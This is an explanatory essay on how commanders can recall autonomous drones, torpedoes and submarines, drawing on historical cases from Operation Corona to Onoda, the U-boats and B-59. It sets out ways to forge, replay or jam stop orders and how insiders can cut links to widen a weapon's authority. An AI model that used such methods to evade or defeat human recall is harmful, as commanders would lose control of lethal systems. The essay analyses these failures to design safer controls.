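On the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, the British began sending forged countermands to German night-fighter pilots by radio. According to SMU's *Operation Corona*, German speakers in Britain posed as the pilots' ground controllers and told them to land immediately, patrol another area or follow a false course. Many were German Jews who had escaped to Britain and had no foreign accent. Listeners noted the frequency the Germans were using, and engineers then had less than two minutes to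 tune a powerful transmitter to it, according to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*. When the Germans switched to female controllers, the British did the same, as Secret WW2's *operation corona claires story* recounts. The pilots could check an order only by its voice and frequency, both of which the British could hear and copy.

### When is it better to obey?

A drone that receives an order to stop can go wrong in two ways. It can obey a forgery and spare launchers that the commander still wants destroyed, or it can ignore a real order and break a ceasefire. Let *C*ₒ be the cost of obeying a forgery, *C*ᵢ the cost of ignoring a real order, and *p* the probability that the message is genuine. Obeying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ₒ, and ignoring has an expected cost of *pC*ᵢ. Obeying is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*C*ₒ < *pC*ᵢ, which rearranges to:

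*p* > *C*ₒ / (*C*ₒ + *C*ᵢ)

If breaking the ceasefire is ten times as bad as sparing the launchers, the drone should stop whenever the probability that the message is genuine exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent, even if the message is probably a fake.

The balance of harm reverses for a battery that protects a city from incoming missiles. Obeying a forged order to stand down could lead to thousands of deaths, while ignoring a real one might only waste some interceptors. If *C*ₒ is ten times *C*ᵢ, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. A message addressed to a whole force should also need more proof, because a forgery that stops one drone out of a hundred does little harm, but one that stops all hundred during a battle could lose the battle.

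The probability *p* depends partly on what the enemy expects the drone to do. Suppose the commander sends a real stop order on 5 percent of flights and the enemy sends a fake one on 20 percent. One message in five is then genuine, which is above the 9 percent threshold, so the drone should obey. But an enemy who notices this will send a fake on every flight. Just under 5 percent of messages (5 in 105) are then genuine, so the drone should ignore them all, including the real ones. The commander can prevent this only with a check that the enemy can't pass.

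### What each check proves

The simplest check is a **pre-shared code**, a word or number that both sides agree on before the mission. Pilots supporting ground troops use such codes to call off attacks. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, the pre-mission instructions often specify the abort code. A code proves that the sender knows the secret, but it isn't tied to the rest of the message. An enemy who overhears it can attach it to a different order, so each code should work only once. An enemy could also guess the code. A random guess at a six-digit code has one chance in a million of being right, but an enemy who can try a thousand codes has one chance in a thousand. Locking the receiver after three wrong codes prevents this, but it lets the enemy block a real recall by sending three wrong codes first.

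A **message authentication code** ties the secret to the message. It works like this:

1. Headquarters and the drone share a secret key.
2. Headquarters feeds the order and the key into a mathematical function, which produces a short tag.
3. Headquarters sends the order and the tag, but not the key.
4. The drone repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if it gets the same tag.

The tag is computed from the order and a secret key, so changing "stop" to "attack" would require a new tag, which nobody can work out without the key. A matching tag therefore proves that someone with the key produced this exact order. But the drone holds the key too. If a thousand drones share one key, an enemy who captures a single drone and extracts the key can command the other 999.

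Giving each drone its own key solves that problem but makes a general recall slow. Sending a thousand separate 16-byte tags takes about 21 minutes over a badly jammed link that carries 100 bits a second.

A **digital signature** avoids this by using two keys. Headquarters signs orders with a private key, and the drones check them with a public key that can't create signatures, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its key to forge orders. The same signature works for every drone, and a common type is 64 bytes long and takes about five seconds to send over the same link.

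None of these stops a replay, in which the enemy records a genuine order and sends it again later. A stop order recorded last week still has a valid signature today. A **counter** prevents this by numbering the orders, so a drone that has accepted order 42 rejects any order numbered 42 or lower. But if the enemy jams the drone while recording order 43, the drone will not have received that order and will accept it whenever the enemy sends it. A **timestamp** limits the delay, because the drone can reject orders more than, say, ten minutes old.

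The ten-minute limit suits attack orders better than stop orders. If jamming delays a recall that the commander signed at 07:20, and it reaches the drone through relays at 09:00, the drone would reject a real order. The drone could instead check a stop order's counter but not its age. The enemy could still deliver a stop order late, but only one that the commander had issued for that mission.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
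|---|---|---|
| Pre-shared code | The sender knows the code | Whether the enemy overheard it, or changed the rest of the message |
| Message authentication code | Someone with the shared key produced this exact order | Whether the key came from a captured drone |
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact order | Whether a thief or a dismissed officer holds the key |
| Counter | The drone has not already accepted this order or a later one | Whether the enemy held the order back |
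| Timestamp | The order is recent, if the clocks are right | Whether the commander has changed their mind since |

Even all of these together don't make a countermand a legitimate correction, because a key, like the code for a permissive action link, keeps working after its holder loses the right to use it. On 7 March 2026, a signature could have proved that the Iranian president had ordered an end to attacks on neighbouring countries, but it couldn't have settled whether the Guards had to obey him.

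A drone can recognise a commander appointed after launch. Before launch, engineers store the defence ministry's public key on board. If the ministry replaces the brigade commander, it signs a short statement naming the successor's key, and the successor sends this statement with the signed recall. The drone checks both signatures before accepting the order. However, it will also keep obeying the old commander until it receives notice of the dismissal. That does little harm if both commanders are telling it to stop, but it is dangerous if the dismissed one is ordering an attack.

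### Can headquarters know that a recall arrived?

The two generals problem in computer science shows what messages over an unreliable link can't achieve. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, attribute the version below to Jim Gray. Two divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

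General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that reply arrived.

No number of messages is enough for a joint attack. With no messages, B doesn't know about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if it didn't arrive. But then *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. A later paper, *Common knowledge revisited*, states that, as a consequence, neither general ever attacks under any plan that guarantees no general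 attacks alone.

A recall is easier than a joint attack because the drone can stop on its own. But headquarters has General A's problem. If a signed acknowledgement comes back, headquarters knows the recall arrived. If nothing comes back, jamming may have blocked either the recall or the reply, and no scheme can guarantee that headquarters will find out which. This has several consequences for design:

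- **The drone should stop on the first valid recall.** If it waited to hear that headquarters had received its acknowledgement, it might wait forever while continuing to attack.
- **Headquarters should treat a silent drone as still dangerous.** It shouldn't send medics into the valley on the assumption that the recall probably worked.
- **Acknowledgements need signatures too.** Otherwise the enemy could fake one, and headquarters would send its own troops under an armed drone.
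- **Headquarters should repeat the recall, preferably by different routes.** If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, 20 attempts have a 99 percent chance. However, a jammer that blocks one attempt on a frequency will probably block the other 19.

A lease avoids this problem. Two sides have common knowledge of a fact when each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that they can't gain common knowledge by sending messages if communication isn't guaranteed. The two sides can still have it if someone gives both of them the information beforehand, such as the fact that a lease ends at noon.

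### Should stopping need less proof than attacking?

Ignoring a real recall is often worse than obeying a forged one, so one proposal is to require less proof for a stop order than for an attack order. Fighter pilots already work roughly this way. According to Fighter Sweep, anyone taking part can call off an attack by saying "ABORT" three times over the radio, unless the participants have agreed to use a code instead. A recall then doesn't have to wait for one particular person, so a soldier who sees children near the target can stop the attack at once.

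An enemy who can fake a stop order can disarm the whole force. This matters most for weapons built to keep attacking under jamming, because a forged message lasting a few seconds could stop them when hours of jamming could not. If a drone already stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, and forging a message would only save some of the power used for jamming.

Commanders can set the level of proof by choosing how many signatures an order requires. Suppose five officers hold separate keys. When an order is needed, each officer has an 80 percent chance of being able to sign it, and over the campaign the enemy has a 2 percent chance of stealing each key.

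| Signatures required | Chance that headquarters can send a real order | Chance that the enemy can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 94.2% | 0.008% |

On these numbers, a sensible rule would require two signatures to stop and three to attack. Moving from one signature to two lowers reliability by less than one percentage point and makes a forged stop 25 times less likely. However, these figures hold only if thefts are unrelated, and a spy who can copy every key from one office defeats all three rules.

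Another partial remedy is a temporary pause. A weakly authenticated message, such as a plain radio call, suspends the drone's permission to attack for 20 minutes. If a properly signed stop order arrives in that time, the drone stops for good; otherwise it resumes. The soldier who saw the children can halt the attack at once, and headquarters has 20 minutes to confirm the order.

An enemy could keep the drone paused all day by sending a fake call every 20 minutes, so the software has to limit the number of pauses. If it allows two on a six-hour patrol, forgeries can take up at most 40 minutes, or 11 percent of the flight. The harder problem is that such a pause is fail-deadly. If the plain call was real but jamming blocks the signed order, the attack goes ahead when the pause ends. The designer could instead keep the drone stopped unless headquarters confirms the attack, but then one fake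 call followed by jamming would prevent it from attacking. The choice again depends on *C*ₒ and *C*ᵢ.

An order to resume an attack is a new attack order, so it should need as much proof as any other attack order, whatever standard of proof applies to an order to stop.

### Hiroo Onoda's war

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting in the Philippines for 29 years after the Second World War ended. His superiors sent him to the island of Lubang in December 1944 to wage a guerrilla war, and forbade him to surrender or kill himself. One of them told him it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens, we'll come back for you" (Dash, 2015, *Final straggler*). The historian Glenn Barnett attributes this promise to General Akira Muto, while History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* attributes it to Major Yoshimi Taniguchi. The order had no end date and would end only when the army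 returned.

American forces took the island in early 1945, and by the following January Onoda had three men left. The men found leaflets announcing Japan's surrender and decided the leaflets were a trick, partly because people were still shooting at them. Late in 1945 aircraft dropped a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the army they belonged to. The men studied the order and decided it was forged.

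One of the four left the group in 1949 and surrendered, which the others saw as a betrayal. In 1952 an aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families. Onoda also received newspapers, and his brother appealed to him over loudspeakers. According to Barnett, he took each appeal as proof that the enemy was growing desperate and that victory was near. He heard about Japan's prosperity on a looted transistor radio and concluded that Japan was winning.

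No ordinary message can convince someone who reasons like this that a recall is genuine. Repeating the recall helps against jamming, but here each repetition made him more suspicious.

Islanders suffered as a result. Dash reports that Onoda and his companions killed 30 of them and wounded 100. HistoryNet describes the victims as civilians, among them Emelio Viaña, a farmer they shot in 1961 while he was having lunch with his two young sons. Philippine soldiers killed one of Onoda's men in 1954 and police killed the last in 1972, leaving Onoda alone.

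In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old Japanese traveller, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda replied that he would stop only on orders from his own chain of command. Suzuki took photographs home as proof, and the Japanese government sent a delegation that included Onoda's brother and Taniguchi, according to Bend Bulletin's *Japanese soldier Onoda hid in jungle 29 years after WWII* (2014). Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, read out an order ending all combat activity. The usual date is 9 March, though Barnett gives 5 March. *Onoda of the Jungle* (Langbart, 2023), a US National Archives article, confirms that Onoda surrendered that month after his commanding officer came and relieved him of duty.

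Onoda may have known that the war was over long before he surrendered. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote his memoir, later wrote that Onoda's account of Japan's defeat was "full of contradictions" (translated in Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*). Tsuda's son claims Onoda told him he had known. Mia Stewart, a filmmaker and Viaña's great-niece, investigated for more than ten years and told HistoryNet that she can't prove it either way. If he did know, better authentication would not have helped, because anyone who doesn't want to stop can call a real order a forgery.

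If Onoda's own account is true, he chose a bad test for whether an order was genuine. He rejected an order from the general who had commanded his whole army, but accepted one from Taniguchi because Taniguchi had briefed him. By then Taniguchi was a bookseller with no command, and the army he spoke for had not existed for almost 30 years.

It was also lucky that Taniguchi was still alive. An officer with a 2 percent chance of dying each year has a 44 percent chance of being dead after 29 years. If any of three such officers could have released Onoda, the chance that all three would be dead is about 9 percent. Tying release to an office rather than to named officers is better still, because somebody can always fill it, but the recipient then needs a way to recognise the new holder.

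If Onoda and his commanders had agreed on a secret phrase before he left for Lubang, he might have stopped fighting in 1945, when the first leaflets arrived. None of the accounts mentions such a phrase. An army that forbade its men to surrender was unlikely to give them a code announcing its defeat, and governments today may be just as reluctant to plan for their own. But a recall matters most in defeat, because the people who sent the weapon may no longer be there to explain what they meant.

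### Keys on long missions

Onoda had to judge messages for 29 years using what he knew in 1944. A weapon on a long mission has a similar problem, because it checks every order with the keys and software it carried at launch. These will probably remain reliable during a six-hour flight, but over months at sea the enemy may steal a key, the government may change, or mathematicians may break the signature scheme.

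With digital signatures, capturing the weapon doesn't help a forger, but stealing the private key from headquarters does. Headquarters can't revoke the key on a weapon it can't reach, so keys that expire quickly are safer, as they are for website certificates. Headquarters could load a weapon with a different public key for each week of its mission and store the matching private keys in separate places. A thief who stole one private key could then forge orders for only that week.

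A British prime minister's letters to submarine commanders can be destroyed when the prime minister leaves office, but destroying the signing keys would leave nobody able to recall a weapon already at sea, because it recognises no others. The new government therefore has to take over the old keys and keep them safe until the last weapon that relies on them has returned. A former minister who kept a copy could also command those weapons. Splitting the keys among several officials makes it harder for one person to take them.

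A signature scheme is secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to forge signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Nobody was yet using HAWK in a working system. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check it by running the code to see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If a weapon relied on a scheme broken in this way, an attacker could forge an order to stop or to attack.

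On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The statement doesn't mention weapons or signatures, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge military orders. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency.

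The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a weapon on a long mission that relies on the affected cryptography was already vulnerable when its owner deployed it. The companies also point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. An enemy might find a weakness and keep it secret, and headquarters would then have no reason to recall anything.

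Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. A weapon that is out of contact can't receive such an update. Even if a message could reach it, the weapon would check the update with the old signature scheme, so an enemy who had broken that scheme could send a forged update containing the enemy's own key. The new signatures also take longer to send. The shortest in NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is 2,420 bytes, which takes more than three minutes at 100 bits a second, compared with five seconds for the older type.

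The replacement therefore has to be on board from the start. A weapon could carry two signature schemes based on different mathematics and require both signatures for an attack order, so an enemy would have to break both schemes to forge the order. It could accept either signature for a stop order. Headquarters could then still recall the weapon after losing one set of keys, but an enemy who broke one scheme could also stop it.

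Designers can build the weapon so that no message can widen its authority after launch. Headquarters could then shorten the mission, remove targets or cancel the attack, but it couldn't add a target or extend the deadline. Anyone who stole the keys or broke the algorithm could disarm the weapon but not redirect it. This works well for a patrol drone, but it is much less attractive for a nuclear deterrent, because disarming it is what an enemy would want to do.

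## What goes wrong when a weapon's orders are weeks old?

Radio hardly penetrates salt water, so a weapon underwater can go for weeks without receiving a countermand. Ships' captains have long had to act on old orders, and the uncrewed submarines that navies are now building will have the same problem with no captain on board.

### Why the sea is the hard case

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs higher frequencies faster. A signal of frequency *f* hertz falls to about 37 percent of its strength every 250/√*f* metres. That distance is 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz (in the FM radio band), 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and 29 metres at 76 hertz.

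| Link | Usable depth or range | Speed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or ordinary radio | Antenna must be above the water | Fast, both ways | Radar or aircraft may spot the antenna |
| Very low frequency (3–30 kHz) | About 15 to 40 metres down | Up to a few hundred bits a second | One way only |
| Extremely low frequency (such as 76 Hz) | Hundreds of metres down | Roughly one bit a minute | One way only |
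| Sound | A few kilometres at useful speeds, much farther at low ones | Slow over long distances | The enemy may hear the reply |

The low-frequency links are one-way because the transmitters need antennas kilometres long. A submarine can receive a recall but can't acknowledge it without coming up. At one bit a minute, a 64-byte digital signature would take about eight and a half hours to send, so the lowest frequencies are mainly useful for a short code that tells a submarine to come up and listen. Acoustic messages are also slow, taking 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, because sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second in water.

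### Which uncrewed submarines can attack?

Several countries have built vehicles that could spend a long time out of contact, but only some of them carry weapons.

| Vehicle | Role | Endurance | Armament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manta Ray (United States) | Research vehicle, tested at sea in 2024 | No public figure, but it can anchor on the seabed to save power | None |
| Orca (United States) | Minelayer | Up to 6,500 nautical miles, or 90 days at 3 knots | Mines |
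| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Surveillance and strike | Not public | Not public |
| Large vehicles China paraded in September 2025 | Not public in any detail | Not public | Not public |
| Poseidon (Russia) | Weapon | Effectively unlimited | Nuclear or conventional warhead |

There seems to be no public report that any of the first four has authority to attack without a human order. The Orca comes closest in practice, because nobody has to approve what its mines do after it releases them. Ghost Shark is the least clear case, because Australia committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet in September 2025 without publishing what the vessels would fire or who would give permission.

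Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026* describes it as operating independently after launch, at depths of up to 1,000 metres and a reported speed of 60 to 70 knots. A 2021 Chatham House report, which Asia Times summarises, covers its range and warhead options.

Vladimir Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon on 28 October 2025 and that the torpedo's reactor had run for "a certain amount of time", according to The War Zone's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025). That is far from showing that the Poseidon can cross an ocean. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) cites Russian military bloggers who say that the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the Poseidon, first went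 to sea in August 2026.

Even if Poseidon operates independently, people presumably choose its target, such as a port or a naval base, before launch, as they would for a missile. But a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour, while a torpedo travelling at 65 knots needs about three and a half days to cover 10,000 kilometres. A government could agree to a ceasefire in that time. At 1,000 metres, the torpedo would be too deep for any of the radio links in the table, so Russia could recall it only by sound or by having it rise to receive a radio signal. Russia has not revealed whether it can do either.

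### How fast does an order go out of date?

Suppose that events which should change an order arrive at random, at a steady average rate *r*. The chance of no such event in a very short time d*t* is 1 − *r* d*t*. Multiplying those chances together over a longer time *t* gives *e*^(−*rt*). The chance that the order is out of date is therefore:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

| Time since last contact | One event every 60 days | One event every 2 days |
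|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.4% | 12% |
| 3 days | 5% | 78% |
| 30 days | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 90 days | 78% | Almost 100% |

The quiet-time column makes a six-hour drone flight look safe and a month at sea look risky. The crisis column matters more because orders don't change at a steady rate. Governments may leave an order alone for months and then change it twice in a week. If a vessel spends 27 quiet days at sea and then 3 days at the crisis rate, the chance that its order is out of date is 86 percent, compared with 39 percent for 30 quiet days.

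A vessel out of contact can't tell whether a crisis has begun. The silence may even be a sign of one, since an enemy is most likely to attack transmitters at the start of a war.

The formula can also overstate the risk, because a later event may undo an earlier one. For example, a ceasefire might collapse and make the old attack order right again. If every event switches the order between right and wrong, the chance that the order is wrong is (1 − *e*^(−2*rt*))/2. That chance is 32 percent after 30 days at the quiet rate and never rises above 50 percent.

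### CSS Shenandoah, 1865

CSS Shenandoah was a Confederate warship that hunted American merchant ships during the Civil War. It was in the Pacific when General Robert E. Lee surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April 1865, and on 22 June it began attacking whaling ships near the Arctic.

That day its officers read newspapers dated up to 22 April that reported Lee's surrender. Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020) quotes their journals. Lieutenant William Whittle wrote, "I do not believe one single word." The ship's surgeon, Charles Lining, found the published letters between Lee and Grant hard to dismiss. One captured whaling captain told them the war was over but had no document to prove it. Over the next week the ship took 24 whalers and spared four, which carried almost 800 prisoners to San Francisco.

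Also on 22 June, the British foreign ministry agreed to forward an order from James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Britain, telling Shenandoah's captain, James Waddell, to stop destroying American property. William Seward, the American secretary of state, later sent a copy to his minister in London in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*. The order was to go to British officials in Nagasaki, Shanghai and Hawaii, and to every British colony where the ship might call. The circular to the colonies went out on 12 July, two weeks after Shenandoah had fired its last shot, and the order never reached the ship.

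Waddell might have doubted the order if it had arrived. It came from a naval agent, through a foreign government, while the Confederate president was in prison. Bulloch also misdated Lee's surrender to 14 April, so a suspicious captain could have compared the letter with his newspapers and called it a forgery.

On 2 August a British merchant ship gave Shenandoah newspapers that were only two weeks old. Waddell believed these, disarmed his ship and sailed to Liverpool. Unlike Hiroo Onoda, he would accept recent news from a neutral stranger.

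The United States accused Waddell of piracy, saying he had continued his attacks after learning of Lee's surrender. He told the British government that he had acted "in ignorance of the serious reverses" and of the end of his government, according to Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025). His officers' journals contradict him about the reverses. But he may well have been unaware that his government had fallen, because his latest newspaper was dated 22 April, when other Confederate armies were still in the field. British law officers found no grounds for a piracy charge on the facts as he stated them. The Spectator found it hard to believe that his letter had cleared him.

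Waddell could have inferred from the age of his information alone that it was probably out of date. His latest news was 61 days old, and even at the quiet rate, news that old has a 64 percent chance of being out of date. His ship had been at sea for about eight months, and for orders that old the chance is 98 percent.

### German submarines, May 1945

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy and Hitler's successor as head of state, ordered all German submarines to stop attacking. The order went out at 3.14 p.m., when 45 boats were in the Atlantic, according to the British official history (quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann, 2000, *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511*). Many boats didn't receive it, some ignored it, and only eight obeyed at once.

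The countermand was easier to recognise than Bulloch's, because it came in the navy's own codes from the man who had commanded the submarine force for most of the war. The main difficulty was getting it to the boats. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* describes two that probably missed it. On the afternoon of 5 May, U-853 sank the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island and killed 12 men. Early the next morning, U-881 was preparing to attack an aircraft carrier when an American escort detected it. American forces sank both submarines with everyone on board. U-2336, which apparently hadn't heard the order either, sank two merchant ships off Scotland on 7 May and killed nine people.

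Writers have often blamed U-853's 24-year-old captain, Helmut Frömsdorf, for a reckless last attack. Hamilton, in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol*, thinks he probably never heard the order to cease attacks. By then German submarines had snorkels, air pipes that let them run their engines underwater. Staying submerged hid them from aircraft but made radio reception worse, and long snorkel cruises damaged their aerials. Flying a drone without a link similarly trades communication for concealment.

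Hamilton estimates that U-853 came up to snorkel for about an hour, sometime between midnight and 4 a.m. If it could receive radio messages only during that hour, a single broadcast at a random time would have had a 4 percent chance of reaching it. His explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it because the crew died and no war diary survives.

The captain of U-234 heard about the surrender on 10 May but suspected an Allied trick. He contacted the commander of another submarine, U-873, who confirmed that the message was genuine. This independent check was better than any Onoda had on Lubang.

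These cases support the model's prediction that orders go out of date faster in a crisis. U-853 had been at sea for 71 days, and for 70 of them its orders were still what its commanders wanted. Hitler's death, the order to stop, the signing of the surrender and its entry into force all came within nine days. Four such events in nine days is about 27 times the quiet rate, and at that pace a day-old order has a 36 percent chance of being out of date.

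### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping small depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans didn't know about the nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, compared the explosions to "sledgehammers on a metal barrel", according to a conference text from the National Security Archive that Daily Kos (2003) reposted.

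The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and seems to have come close to using the torpedo. The men who later described the incident disagree about when and how.

| Witness | Where he was | What he described |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio interception | On board, but not on the conning tower | Savitsky wanted to fire, then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced |
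| Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff | On the conning tower with Savitsky | After they surfaced, aircraft fired past them. The captain could have dived and used his weapons |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not on board | After they surfaced, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but Arkhipov calmed him |

Orlov's account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), places the outburst before the submarine surfaced. The other two come from National Security Archive (2022). Ketov added that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

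Of the three, only Arkhipov was on the tower, but he never mentioned a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He disliked the story and thought it defamed the Soviet military, so he had a reason to leave things out. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 also omits the incident. Savitsky probably panicked and gave some kind of order, but the familiar story of one man saving the world in a besieged submarine depends mostly on accounts from people who weren't on the tower.

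Savitsky's authority to use the torpedo is also uncertain. The conference text describes orders that permitted him to use it if an attack made a hole in the hull, but his written orders don't appear to be public. Arkhipov believed that in a war the commander certainly had authority to use his weapons.

Orders that are still current can be carried out by mistake, and the staleness model doesn't cover this danger. It gives a 35 percent chance that B-59's orders were out of date after 26 days at sea, but they were probably still what Moscow wanted. The captain nearly acted because he wrongly believed war had begun, and he couldn't ask. A drone with permission to attack "if war begins" could make the same mistake if its software counted nearby explosions as proof.

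### Listening on a schedule

One remedy is for the vessel to come up and listen at agreed times, which resets the clock in the model. More frequent listening keeps orders fresher but gives the enemy more chances to find it. If each visit to the surface carries a 0.5 percent risk of detection, the trade-off looks like this:

| Schedule | Average chance the order is out of date, quiet | Average chance, crisis | Chance of detection over 30 days |
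|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 0.8% | 21% | 14% |
| Every 6 hours | 0.2% | 6% | 45% |

Very low frequency radio helps because the vessel can listen just below the surface. The link works in only one direction, but that is enough for a lease, since the holder only has to receive renewals. At 100 bits a second, headquarters could send a short renewal with a 64-byte signature in under ten seconds and repeat it all day, and the vessel would never have to reveal itself by replying.

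This requires transmitters that survive the start of a war. They are large, fixed and easy to find, so an enemy might destroy them first.

### Narrowing authority with time

Permission can also shrink as the order gets older, starting with the acts that would do most harm if the order were wrong. As with the drone in the valley, let *L* be the loss from wrongly holding back and *H* the harm from wrongly attacking. Setting the chance that the order still stands, *e*^(−*rt*), equal to *H*/(*L* + *H*) gives the longest time that the permission should last:

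*t* = (1/*r*) ln(1 + *L*/*H*)

| Act | *H* compared with *L* | Limit at the quiet rate | Limit at the crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink a merchant ship | 9 times as large | 6 days | 5 hours |
| Sink a warship | Equal | 42 days | 33 hours |
| Follow a warship and record its movements | One-ninth as large | 138 days | 4.6 days |

The ratios are invented, but the order of the rows is probably right. An uncrewed vessel that loses contact would stop attacking merchant ships within days but could keep watching for months. Since the vessel can't detect whether a crisis has begun, a cautious designer would set limits much closer to those in the crisis column.

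Waddell had a milder option, which he used for six of the 38 ships he captured. He released them on bond, letting their captains go free in return for a written promise of payment after the war. If he had bonded all the whalers in June, the Confederacy could have claimed the money if it still existed, and if it didn't, nobody would have lost a ship. Bonding is less useful to a warship today, but software can still be designed to favor reversible acts, such as tracking a ship, over irreversible ones.

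### Permission to patrol and permission to attack

An Orca travelling at 3 knots needs about 42 days to cross 3,000 nautical miles. If its permission to lay mines lasted six days from departure, that permission would expire long before it arrived. It makes more sense to give the Orca long-lasting permission to travel and watch, and to send a separate, short-lived permission to act once it arrives. Strategic Air Command's bombers worked this way under positive control.

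On the submarine B-59, requiring separate permission would have meant fitting the nuclear torpedo with a permissive action link, a lock whose code would be held in Moscow. Even if Savitsky, the captain, had panicked, he could not have started a nuclear war, and he would still have had his ordinary torpedoes.

The same rule would have made Germany's submarines nearly useless in 1945. If U-853 had needed fresh confirmation every three days, its poor radio reception would probably have kept it from attacking, including on 23 April, when it sank an American patrol boat and killed most of the crew. Dönitz would hardly have accepted that while he still wanted the war to continue. A navy that fights far from home with unreliable radio has a strong reason to authorize attacks before its vessels leave.

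Poseidon is the hardest weapon to fit into this scheme because launching it is already an attack. Its designers could have it stop short of the target, come up and wait for a final order. But if Russia wants the torpedo to retaliate after an attack has destroyed Moscow, nobody may be left to send that order. A British submarine commander in that position has a letter of last resort and can still decide how to act on it, but Poseidon has no crew to make that decision.

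## Can insiders cut communications to take or keep power?

A government's own signals officers and security services can usually cut its communications more easily than an enemy can, because they run the equipment. Conspirators tried to cut off Hitler in July 1944 and the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991. Both coups collapsed within days. In 1944 communications came back too soon, and in 1991 Gorbachev stayed cut off but the army was reluctant to shoot. Orders given in advance could make such a plot easier, because forces may keep carrying them out while nobody can reach them.

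### How a cut link can transfer power

The danger from insiders follows in a few steps:

1. Some units may do more when they are out of contact than when they are in contact.
2. Such a unit usually can't tell whether an enemy, a fault or somebody on its own side broke the link.
3. Anyone who breaks the link therefore widens the unit's authority, without forging an order or persuading anybody.
4. The people who run the link can break it.
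5. They therefore control part of the commander's authority, though nobody granted it to them.

Suppose an attack normally needs signatures from two of five officers, and each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two join is about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the unit may also attack if it loses communication, and any of 30 technicians can cut the link. If each technician also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, the chance that at least one does is about 3 percent. Both figures are rough because real plotters recruit one another, but letting a unit attack when it loses communication adds many people whose loyalty matters.

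Insiders could exploit a standing order in three ways:

| Method | What insiders do | What the unit has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Cut contact so that a standing order takes effect | Gain authority when it loses contact |
| Shielding | Cut contact so that a countermand can't arrive | Carry on when it loses contact |
| Outlasting | Write an order that stays in force after the government changes | Keep obeying an order that nobody has renewed |

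Shielding needs the least preparation, because it works on any weapon that keeps operating by default after losing contact. Outlasting can happen without a plot, as it did with Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. A deliberate version would depend on secrecy, and secrecy is one reason the Cold War's stay-behind networks later alarmed parliaments.

### Operation Valkyrie, July 1944

Valkyrie began as an official German army plan to mobilise reinforcements quickly. Staff officers wrote it in the winter of 1941–42, according to *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019). General Friedrich Olbricht, who ran the army office responsible and opposed the regime, extended it to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. The army formally issued the plan on 31 July 1943. Every Friday, the commanders of Germany's military districts reported to Olbricht's staff how many Valkyrie troops were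 ready, so the conspirators had an up-to-date count of the forces for their coup.

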